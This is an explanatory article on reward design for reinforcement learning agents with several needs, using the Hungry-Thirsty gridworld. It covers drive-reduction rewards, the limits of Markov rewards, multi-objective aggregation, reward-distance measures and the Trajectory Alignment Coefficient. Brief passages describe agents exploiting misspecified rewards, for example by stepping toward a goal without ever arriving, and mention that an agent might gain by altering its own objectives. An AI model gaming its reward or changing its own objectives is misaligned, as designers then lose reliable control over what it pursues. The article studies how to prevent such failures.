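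A rating of single states also leaves out how long the agent spends in each one. An agent that stays put spends 91% of its steps hungry but not thirsty, which that expert ranked as the second-best state. An agent travelling to food nine steps away spends 23% of its steps in the best state, 36% in the second-best and 42% in the worst. Another participant noticed part of this while revising a reward. They said they had set the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty too high because the agent "will be penalized on the way back" to the water.

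Knowing about accumulation didn't always help. The participant who submitted (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0) said during the session that a positive reward for being only hungry was a mistake, especially alongside a negative one for being hungry and thirsty, because the agent would collect reward at the water instead of searching for food. Their submitted reward has that combination. Changing the signs would not have fixed the problem, because subtracting 0.5 from all four values gives (−0.55, 0, 0, 0.5), which no longer rewards being only hungry but leaves both gaps and the optimal policy unchanged. Knox, a co-author of the study, notes that such shifts are harmless whenever all trajectories from a state have the same length, as they do here.

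### What this means for people who give feedback

People who give feedback can make the same mistake without seeing a reward function. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work by Knox and Stone, who found that non-experts training an agent with feedback also largely ignored accumulation. If a system asks people how good each moment looks and adds up their answers as rewards, it may learn something close to (−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0).

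It therefore matters what a question asks people to judge. A clip of a hungry and thirsty agent walking back to the water shows the worst situation in the domain, but someone judging the decision would give it full marks because no other action would be better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If the learning method assumes that they are adding up rewards, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one in the same state. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox et al., 2024) found that a model based on regret predicted real people's preferences better than one based on summed rewards.

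Adding up praise for good decisions can cause its own failures. Knox describes an agent that receives 1 for every step towards a goal and 0 otherwise, so it earns more by never arriving. In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, an agent rewarded for each step towards whatever it needs would get nothing for eating, so once it reached the food, it would earn more by repeatedly stepping away and coming back.

One remedy is to ask people to compare clips of behaviour long enough to show the consequences. The length needed depends on the layout. A trip takes 11 + m steps on average and reaches the food without thirst with probability 0.9ᴸ, so a travelling agent starts a new round of meals about once every (11 + m)/0.9ᴸ steps. This interval is 19 steps when the food is three steps away, 44 when it is nine and 103 when it is 16. A ten-step clip from the hardest layout will usually show a hungry agent walking,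 which looks no better than a hungry agent standing at the water.

The choice of clips also matters. At a distance of nine steps, the agent turns back hungry on about six trips in ten. People who see only successful trips will overestimate the value of travelling, while people who see only failed ones will conclude that the agent should have stayed where it was. More generally, Knox points out that a correct reward has to match a person's ordering of gambles as well as of certain outcomes. In his driving example, a crash has a return of −50, staying parked has 0 and a successful trip has 10. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so an optimal agent would take it even if everyone involved would rather stay parked.

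Whole trajectories can also be used to check an existing reward quickly. The tester takes two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way and checks whether the better one has the higher return. Under (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0), 200 steps at the water have a return of about 90 with no meals, while 200 steps of travelling to food nine steps away have a return of about 77 with 45 meals. Knox and his co-authors applied this check to published rewards for autonomous driving, comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards they could test gave the car that crashed the higher return.

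## Choosing between one reward and several

The gridworld rewards in the last section gave one fixed number to each combination of hunger and thirst. But most needs vary in degree, and a unit of food matters more to an agent that lacks four units than to an agent that lacks one. A single number per step can represent this if it depends on how hungry and thirsty the agent is. But a single number can't represent every way of weighing one need against another, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

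### Reward as a fall in drive

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals choose their actions to reduce their drives. Keramati and Gutkin later built a reward function on this idea, and Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the theory. Each need has a set point, the level at which it is satisfied. The drive D measures how far the agent is from all its set points, and the reward for a step is the fall in drive:

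R = D(before) − D(after)

The theory allows many drive functions. A simple one is the sum of squared deficits, D = h² + t², where h and t are the units of food and water the agent lacks.

| Hunger | Thirst | Drive | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 17 | 17 − 10 = 7 | 17 − 16 = 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 17 | 17 − 16 = 1 | 17 − 10 = 7 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 − 17 = −1 | 16 − 9 = 7 |

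Food gives more reward when the agent is mainly hungry, water gives more when it is mainly thirsty, and overeating brings a penalty. Fixed rewards can't do this. If a unit of food always gives a reward of 3 and a unit of water always gives 2, food gives more reward regardless of the agent's needs. An agent with fixed rewards may still alternate between food and water, but only if the environment forces it to, as the Hungry-Thirsty domain does by stopping a thirsty agent from eating.

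The drive function also determines how the needs interact. If D is the sum of the squared deficits, thirst has no effect on the reward for food. If D is the square root of that sum, a unit of food at hunger 4 gives a reward of 0.96 when thirst is 1 but only 0.66 when thirst is 4. Yoshida and colleagues report that experimenters have observed this kind of competition between needs in animals.

Squaring the deficits also makes the agent risk-averse. At hunger 4, a certain meal of two units gives a reward of 12, while an equal chance of four units or nothing gives an average reward of 8.

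In an endless task with bounded drive, the return simplifies to

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent maximises its return by keeping its later drives low. This holds only with discounting. At γ = 1, the return over an episode is the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent that starves for 199 steps and then eats until full earns the same return as one that eats promptly. Anyone who fits a drive-reduction reward to undiscounted clips has the same problem, because each clip's return ignores the drives between its start and end.

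The drive-reduction reward also resembles potential-based shaping with Φ = −D, which would add D(s) − γD(s′) to the reward and leave the best policy unchanged. The drive-reduction reward equals this shaping term minus a penalty of (1 − γ)D(s′) on every step. Only the penalty affects which policy is best, and at γ = 0.99 it is 1% of the drive.

Drive reduction doesn't reward an agent for starving itself before a large meal. As hunger grows from 0 to 4, the agent loses 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and it earns the same 16 back by later eating four units of food. Rewarding the fall in drive at meals without penalizing the rise between them is a serious design mistake, because the agent then earns more by starving itself first. It collects 16 for four units if it waits until hunger reaches 4, but only 4 if it eats each unit as soon as it needs it.

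Keramati and Gutkin's original theory assumed that the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach its set points once and stop. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) lets the needs change on their own and shows that the theory's main results still hold.

### Goals that depend on what has already happened

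A drive-reduction reward works because the state includes the agent's deficits. If the state leaves out something the goal depends on, there may be no suitable reward.

Suppose an agent chooses between eating and drinking every morning and again every evening. It needs one meal and one drink a day, in either order, but its state contains only the time of day. Let e₁ and d₁ be the morning rewards for eating and drinking, and e₂ and d₂ the evening rewards. The possible plans earn:

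| Plan | Meets both needs? | Daily reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eat, then drink | Yes | e₁ + d₂ |
| Drink, then eat | Yes | d₁ + e₂ |
| Eat twice | No | e₁ + e₂ |
| Drink twice | No | d₁ + d₂ |

The rewards of the two good plans add up to e₁ + e₂ + d₁ + d₂, and so do those of the two bad plans. Therefore, no choice of the four numbers can make both good plans earn more than both bad ones. Discounting the evening rewards doesn't help, because it shrinks e₂ and d₂ by the same factor.

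This is a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on earlier history. They prove that some tasks have no such reward for each of three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. Another of their examples is a task in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

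These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and nearly always found some sets that no reward could express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. So finding a valid reward for each gridworld layout separately would not show that a single reward can serve every layout.

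The daily example is less of a problem if only behaviour matters. A reward of 1 for eating in the morning, 1 for drinking in the evening and 0 otherwise makes one good plan optimal. The equally good reverse plan gets 0, less than either bad plan, so this reward passes the behavioural test but fails the ranking test.

Preference learning can fail more completely. Suppose a person compares each good plan with each bad one equally often and always picks the good one. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all four plans the same return, so the model gives every choice a probability of 50%, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

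Recording whether the agent has already eaten or drunk that day fixes the problem while keeping the reward to one number per step. If the agent starts each day lacking one unit each of food and water, drive reduction with squared deficits gives a total reward of 2 for either good plan and 0 for either bad one.

### Combining objectives without fixed weights

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when a single Markov reward can replace several. They required the single reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments. They proved that this is possible only if the correct ranking orders policies by a fixed weighted sum of the objectives' expected returns.

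This excludes several natural ways to balance needs, except in special cases where the needs don't really compete. One is max-min, which scores a policy by the need it serves worst. Others give one need strict priority, count how many needs reach a minimum level, or maximise one need once another has reached its minimum. In the daily example, max-min gives the good plans a score of 1 and the bad plans 0. A weighted sum always gives the good plans the average of the two bad plans' scores, so it can't rank them above both bad plans.

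Weighted sums can also miss a reasonable compromise. In the earlier invented figures, shuttling gives 60 steps without hunger and 110 without thirst, and staying at the water gives 0 and 180. If the intermediate policy instead gives only 30 and 140, someone who insists on at least 30 steps without hunger, and otherwise wants as little thirst as possible, would choose it. No weighted sum ranks it first, because shuttling does at least as well when the weight on hunger is 0.5 or more, and staying does at least as well when that weight is 0.57 or less.

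If a coin toss before each episode decides between shuttling and staying, the agent never eats in half of the episodes, even though the averages of 30 and 145 look better than the compromise's. A tester who wants both needs met in every episode should therefore apply the combining rule to each episode rather than to averages across episodes.

Soft maximin is a compromise between adding up the objectives and looking only at the worst one. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested several versions. The most successful transforms each objective's value x before adding:

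f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Suppose one action has a value of 3 for hunger and −1 for thirst, while another has 0.5 for each. Adding these values gives the first action 2 and the second 1. Applying the transformation before adding gives −0.33 and 0.81, so the more balanced action now ranks higher.

The result depends on the units. If we measure thirst in units ten times as large, the thirst values become −0.1 and 0.05, and the lopsided action wins by 1.28 to 0.45. Anyone using soft maximin has to decide how large a loss on one need is comparable to a given loss on another.

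Smith and colleagues compared their functions with a method that first brings a safety objective up to a threshold and then maximises performance. In one of their four gridworlds, an agent delivers bottles and may drop and break one on the way. During training in this task, the function above scored 5.57 and the threshold method scored 2.55. When the researchers multiplied the safety reward by 100, the function scored −4.33 and the threshold method scored −0.21. All the methods eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the differences mostly reflect mistakes made during learning.

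Transforming each need's running total can solve the daily example, but transforming each step's rewards and adding them can't, because that produces another Markov reward. With ln(1 + x) applied to the totals, one meal and one drink score 1.39, while two meals score 1.10. The agent then has to know the totals so far, which again means adding them to the state.

### Needs with different discount rates

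Even a simple sum can fail if the needs have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives:

| Plan | Total value |
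|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But on the next step the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It keeps postponing work and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice, that today's plans for tomorrow match tomorrow's preferences, and that options that are equally good under every objective are equally good under the combined preference. No Markov combination can satisfy these conditions for all objectives with different discount factors. The problem does not arise when the discount factors are equal.

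He also shows that one extra parameter per objective is enough to avoid it. In the example, one can discount everything at 0.9 and multiply the reward for play by 5/9 after each step. Play is then worth 0.5 on the first step, more than the 0.3 for work, but only 0.28 on the second. The agent now plays once and then works, as planned, if its state records how far the reward for play has shrunk.

### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

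The background to these results is the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. It was proposed by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), arguing that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities.

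*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories. It shows that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A verdict on every pair, even if it is a tie | Declining to compare a hungry life with a thirsty one |
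| Transitivity | No circular preferences | Food over water, water over rest, rest over food |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third option doesn't reverse a preference | Maximising meals subject to a limit on average thirst |
| Continuity | A gamble between the best and worst of three options can equal the middle one | Accepting no extra thirst for any number of meals |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An identical earlier step can shrink a preference but not reverse it | One meal and one drink a day, in either order |

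The independence axiom is the least obvious. Suppose the agent should eat as much as possible while keeping its average water balance at zero or above. Plan A gives 10 meals and a balance of 0, and plan B gives 30 meals and a balance of −5, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose each plan is replaced by a gamble with a 50% chance of that plan and a 50% chance of a third plan that gives no meals and a balance of 10. Both gambles meet the limit on average, but the one with B averages 15 meals and the one with A averages 5, so the preference reverses.

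If preferences satisfy the first four axioms but not temporal γ-indifference, a single reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step equals the rise in the history's utility, much as drive reduction rewards each fall in drive. Bowling and colleagues therefore recommend adding information to the state in some of these cases. Adding information can't help if a preference violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals whose values are incomparable.

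In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and his co-authors, who claim that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. One reward can represent weighted combinations, but the claim about risk needs a qualification. Skalse and Abate prove that, at discount factors of 0.5 or more, no Markov reward can reproduce a standard risk-averse version of an existing return across all trajectories. The drive-reduction agent could be cautious about food only because its state recorded how much it lacked.

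Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst and other needs, and that the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. This is weak evidence against a single reward, since a single reward based on drive reduction also makes food more valuable to a hungry animal. Their argument about changing priorities is stronger. An agent that learns how its actions affect each need separately can adapt almost immediately when the weights on those needs change, while an agent that has seen only the combined reward has to learn again.

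The safety argument for using several objectives is that each can limit the damage from pursuing the others too hard. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert make this argument in an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They acknowledge that more objectives may make behaviour harder to predict, that an agent might gain by altering or removing one of its own objectives, and that there is no settled way to put objectives on comparable scales.

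One commenter objected that an agent which combines its objectives into one score still has a single, more complicated objective. That is correct, but this objective may have no equivalent Markov reward, as the max-min example shows. The commenter also saw advantages in keeping a separate number for each objective, because people can inspect the numbers and change how the agent combines them while it is running.

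### A rule for choosing

To guide the choice, designers can ask the people whose preferences matter whether the agent should take food or water at hunger 4 and thirst 1, and then at hunger 1 and thirst 4.

If the trade-off between needs is the same at every level of need, a scalar reward with fixed weights is enough. It is also enough if only one need matters for its own sake and the environment makes the others necessary, as in the standard Hungry-Thirsty domain.

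If people's preferences change with the agent's needs but they agree on when those preferences should change, a scalar reward that depends on the agent's internal state is appropriate. The state must include everything the preferences depend on, such as the current deficits, whether the agent has eaten today, or how far each need's discount has progressed. This is the best default for a small gridworld in which both needs matter, because this information adds few states and value iteration still works.

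A vector reward is the better choice if people disagree about the trade-off, decline to make it, or may change their minds after training. Someone still has to choose a rule for combining the separate rewards when the agent acts, and fixed weights will miss some compromises. If the rule depends on past meals or drinks, the agent's state must include a record of them, as it would with a scalar reward.

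## Measuring whether a learned reward reflects each need

Someone has to check what the algorithm has learned, whichever form of reward the designer chooses. Existing measures compare the agent's behaviour, the reward values, or the reward's ranking of trajectories. All of them can give a good score to a reward that leaves out a need, often because they combine the needs into a single number.

### Task performance for each need

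The most direct test is to train an agent on the learned reward, or compute the optimal policy for it, and count how often the agent meets each need. In the Hungry-Thirsty domain, this means reporting steps without hunger and steps without thirst separately, next to a benchmark from the same layout. With food nine steps from the water, for example, an agent that never leaves the water would rank first on a combined total, with 156% of the best eating strategy's steps without thirst but 0% of its steps without hunger.

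Separate counts also help when the objectives aren't needs. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, learned a reward for aggressive driving in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 and judged the agents trained on it by collisions, time off the track, overtaking attempts and final position. These agents collided more and left the track more often than agents trained on the default reward, but were not significantly better at overtaking or in final position, a pattern that a single score would have hidden.

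Judging a reward by the resulting behaviour can mislead. A good reward looks bad if training fails, as it did for DQN in the homeostasis benchmarks. An agent can also behave well with a bad reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward appears to be right. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the person's least preferred state. Similarly, the expert's reward worked in adjacent corners but failed in opposite ones.

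### Comparing the rewards directly

If the true reward is known, a tester can compare it with the learned one without training an agent. Rescaling and potential-based shaping change a reward's values without changing the best policy, so subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work. Gleave and colleagues introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes both effects before measuring the distance between the two rewards.

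It first replaces each reward with a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently at random, and E is the average over them. If shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the first term inside the brackets contributes −γΦ(s′) and the second contributes Φ(s), which cancel the shaping. The remaining constants also cancel, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form.

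EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. Doubling a reward doesn't change the distance, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves its correlation with other rewards the same.

For a reward with one number per state, the standard form is γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average. EPIC depends only on how well the two lists of four numbers correlate, weighted by how often each state occurs in the test data. The table gives the distance from the task metric, (0, 0, 1, 1), under two weightings. One counts the four states equally, and the other uses their frequencies for an agent travelling to food nine steps away (about 39%, 38%, 2% and 20%, in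 the usual order).

| Reward | Better at nine steps | Distance, equal weights | Distance, travelling agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5) | Travelling | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| (−0.1, 0, −0.05, 1) | Travelling | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0) | Staying | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| (−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0) | Staying | 0.52 | 0.42 |

With equal weights, the third reward is closer to the task metric than the second, even though only the second favours travelling. This is mainly because being thirsty but not hungry counts for a quarter of the comparison, although the agent is almost never in that state. Weighting each state by how often the travelling agent is in it puts the rewards in the right order.

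Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return the agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, provided the test data cover the transitions that the optimal policies make. The guarantee is loose, however, and at γ = 0.99 it rules nothing out for any reward in the table, because the limit exceeds the largest possible return.

In their experiments, the distance was more informative than the guarantee. In a maze where the agent had to go around a wall to reach a goal, a reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.07. Agents trained on it scored −5.57, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them scored −27.3 and −30.7.

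The researchers also built a reward to defeat the measure, with a large bonus in a remote spot that random movement rarely reached. Its distance was 0.017 on data from random movement, but 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Agents trained on it scored −30.4. Similarly, a reward that handles thirst badly will look accurate if the test data contain few thirsty states.

EPIC has a further problem when the learned reward is a neural network. Because EPIC draws states independently, it evaluates the reward on impossible steps, such as jumping from the food to the water in one move. The smaller Hungry-Thirsty grid has 64 × 6 × 64 = 24,576 combinations of state, action and next state, and at most about 6% of them can occur. The network has never been trained on the rest, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

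To avoid this, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to sample plausible next states. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that both measures become unreliable when the data contain only a small share of the possible transitions, and proposes a variant with extra averaging terms for that case.

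### Distances that depend on the environment

EPIC gives one distance for all layouts, since it ignores which steps are possible and how likely they are. A single distance is useful if the environment may change, but it can't show that a reward works at three steps and fails at nine. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that take the environment into account.

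STARC distances also ignore differences that don't affect the expected reward of any action, while EPIC counts them. Suppose one reward subtracts 1 whenever thirst returns, and an otherwise identical reward instead subtracts 0.1 on every step that starts without thirst. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each of those steps, so the two penalties have the same expected value for every action, and every policy has the same expected return under both rewards. STARC therefore treats the two rewards as the same in this environment.

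One version replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random, and S′ is the next state that the environment produces. The result measures how much better an action is than the fixed policy's average behaviour in that state. The method then rescales both standard forms to the same size and measures the distance between them.

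The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible returns, and that a large distance means trusting the wrong reward leads to a large loss for at least one pair of policies. They show that EPIC and DARD lack these guarantees.

Researchers tested the reward distances EPIC, DARD and STARC on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation between the distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. Changing how they measured size and distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.87, while one such change cut EPIC's to 0.05, so researchers should state exactly which version they use when they publish a distance.

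Estimates of the distance between two rewards can be far too high when they are computed from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, a shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0 from it, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order was right, but a tester who saw only the 0.90 would have rejected a good reward. Including a shaped copy of the true reward in every comparison shows how much of an estimated distance is noise.

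Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing V can take as much work as learning a policy, which these measures are supposed to avoid. That matters for a robot but not for a gridworld with 64 states. STARC is also stricter than the validity test by value iteration, which is a more relevant limitation here. A valid reward needs only the right optimal policy, so it can still rank two poor policies in the wrong order, which gives it a positive distance from the task metric.

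### Agreement with a person's ranking

All these distances need a true reward, which is usually missing when people learn rewards in practice. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) needs only a person's rankings. For each pair of trajectories, the tester checks whether the one the person prefers also has the higher return under the learned reward. Then

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

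where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X₀ the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the number tied only for the person.

In Knox's driving example, the reward ranks a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked, while a person would rather stay parked. The other two options are a successful trip and a crash. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five of the six pairs and differs only on this one, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

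In an endless task, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves TAC unchanged. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged, but only if the trajectories in each pair have the same starting state or the same distribution of starting states. For example, if the potential is 1 without thirst and 0 with it, shaping subtracts 1 from the return of a trajectory that starts without thirst and nothing from one that starts thirsty. This reverses their ranking if the first trajectory's return was higher by less than 1. In finite episodes, the final states can have a similar effect.

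If a person declines to compare two trajectories because each is better for a different need, the tester can leave the pair out, since TAC works with incomplete rankings. Recording a tie instead would lower the score of any reward that ranks one trajectory above the other.

TAC depends heavily on which trajectories the person ranks. If every trajectory comes from an agent that travels between food and water, the reward (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0) can rank them correctly and get a TAC of 1. The optimal policy for this reward at nine steps is to stay at the water, but the sample contains no example of that. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, and takes them from partly trained agents.

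Scores from a few trajectories can correlate strongly with scores from many. Across 54 Hungry-Thirsty rewards, the average correlation with scores from 1,200 trajectories was 0.83 for 12 trajectories and 0.93 for 25. The scores measure agreement with a ranking by meals alone, so these correlations don't show how many trajectories a tester needs to detect a neglected second need.

### Two user studies of TAC

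*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* also tested whether TAC helps people choose a reward. Eleven practitioners saw a ranking, supposedly by a domain expert, of 12 Hungry-Thirsty trajectories and chose between pairs of ready-made rewards. Each person worked under three conditions: with the rewards alone, with TAC scores added, and with both TAC scores and a plot comparing the rankings. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward ate more.

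| Condition | Success rate | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| With TAC | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| With TAC and plot | 0.95 | 1.83 |

The headline results were that with TAC, the success rate was 41% higher, workload was lower by a factor of 1.5, and 82% of participants preferred TAC. Participants voted on which condition gave the most useful information, and the 82% combines the votes for both conditions with TAC. Participants also tended to decide faster with TAC, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the measured time excluded the work of producing a ranking.

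The success rates probably overstate how useful TAC is. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, which the researchers also used to judge whether a choice was successful. So participants with TAC saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the standard used to judge their choices. The choices were also lopsided. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two meals per episode, while those trained on the better one averaged 30 to 52.

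Some of the worse rewards may not have been wrong. In five pairs, the worse reward was (−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0) or (−0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0). By the earlier travel-or-stay condition, both favour travelling at every distance on the small grid, up to nine steps. The agents probably did badly because they collected 0.2 per step near the water and never learned to go further. In these pairs, success may have meant choosing the reward that was easier to learn from.

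In a second study with a harder task, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see each trajectory's return under their current weights, and six also saw the TAC score.

Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the six people with TAC and 20% for the five without (one-sided p = 0.042). Participants with TAC reported 30% lower workload but still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it, so the researchers trained rewards directly on a smooth version of the score.

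This is better evidence that the score itself helps, because the other group could have worked out the same agreement from the returns. But it depends on very few people. The control group had five people, and its mean and standard error were both 0.20, so one reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never. One more successful reward in that group would have doubled its average. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

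Neither study shows that TAC protects a neglected need. The Hungry-Thirsty ranking counted only meals, and the Lunar Lander agents were judged only by where they landed.

### How an overall score hides a missing need

Suppose a person compares 20 pairs of trajectories and cares about both food and water. In 16 pairs the trajectories differ only in food, and in the other four they differ only in water. A learned reward that ignores water gets all 16 food pairs right and ties on the four water pairs, so

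TAC = 16 / √(20 × 16) = 0.89

Most people would take 0.89 as a good result, even though the reward ties all four water pairs. The tester can avoid this problem by computing agreement separately for each need. TAC is undefined for the water pairs because the ties make its formula 0/0, but a simpler measure, (P − Q) divided by the number of pairs, gives 0.

| Learned reward | Overall TAC | Food agreement | Water agreement |
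|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores water, with exact ties | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores water, but noise gets two pairs right and two wrong | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers less water | 0.60 | 1 | −1 |
| Right about water, wrong on four food pairs | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last two rewards have the same overall score, although one has water backwards and the other is occasionally wrong about food. Muslimani and colleagues suggest a similar breakdown by reward feature as future work.

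Four water pairs are too few, because a noisy reward that ignores water would get all four right by chance about 6% of the time. It is better to collect the same number of pairs for each need, even if one need comes up much less often in ordinary behaviour.

Perfect agreement on the food pairs and the water pairs doesn't test how the reward trades one need against the other. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0.01 for each step without thirst ranks every pair in both groups correctly, but it also ranks a trajectory with 99 extra thirsty steps above one with a single extra hungry step. The tester therefore needs a third group of pairs, in which one trajectory is better for food and the other for water.

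Reward distances have the same weakness. If the true reward gives 0.8 for not being hungry and 0.2 for not being thirsty, its values in the four states are (0, 0.2, 0.8, 1). A learned reward of (0, 0, 1, 1) ignores thirst, yet its EPIC distance from the true reward is only 0.12 when the states are weighted equally. To interpret a distance, a tester can delete one need at a time from the true reward and measure how far each result is from the original. Here, deleting thirst gives a distance of 0.12, so a learned reward at that distance is no closer to the true reward than one that ignores thirst.

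### Changing one need at a time

A single-need test changes one need, holds everything else fixed and checks how the learned reward changes. The Hungry-Thirsty domain has four such comparisons, two for each need. The table shows these comparisons for rewards of the usual form (a, b, c, d), where a is the reward for being both hungry and thirsty, b for being only hungry, c for being only thirsty and d for being neither.

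| Reward | Relieve thirst while hungry (b − a) | Relieve thirst while not hungry (d − c) | Relieve hunger while thirsty (c − a) | Relieve hunger while not thirsty (d − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5) | 0.04 | −0.5 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| (−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0) | 1.3 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

If people dislike thirst for its own sake, all four differences should be positive. If thirst matters only because it prevents eating, zeros in the thirst columns are fine.

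The signs of the differences don't predict behaviour. Both experts' rewards, in the last two rows, have positive differences throughout but fail when the food is far away, while the task metric works even though it doesn't respond to thirst. Their sizes are more useful, because the travel-or-stay condition compares d − b with b − a. The −0.5 in the second row has little effect because the agent is rarely thirsty without also being hungry.

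With a neural network, the tester has to repeat the comparison in many situations and report both the average response and how often it has the wrong sign. The tester should use situations that can occur in normal play. A meal relieves hunger for only one step, so the agent is normally free of hunger only on the food's square. Testing the network with an agent that is at the water and not hungry would measure how the network extrapolates to a situation it wasn't trained on.

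Shaping can make a reward respond to a need without changing the best policy, as in the earlier example of adding a thirst potential to the task metric.

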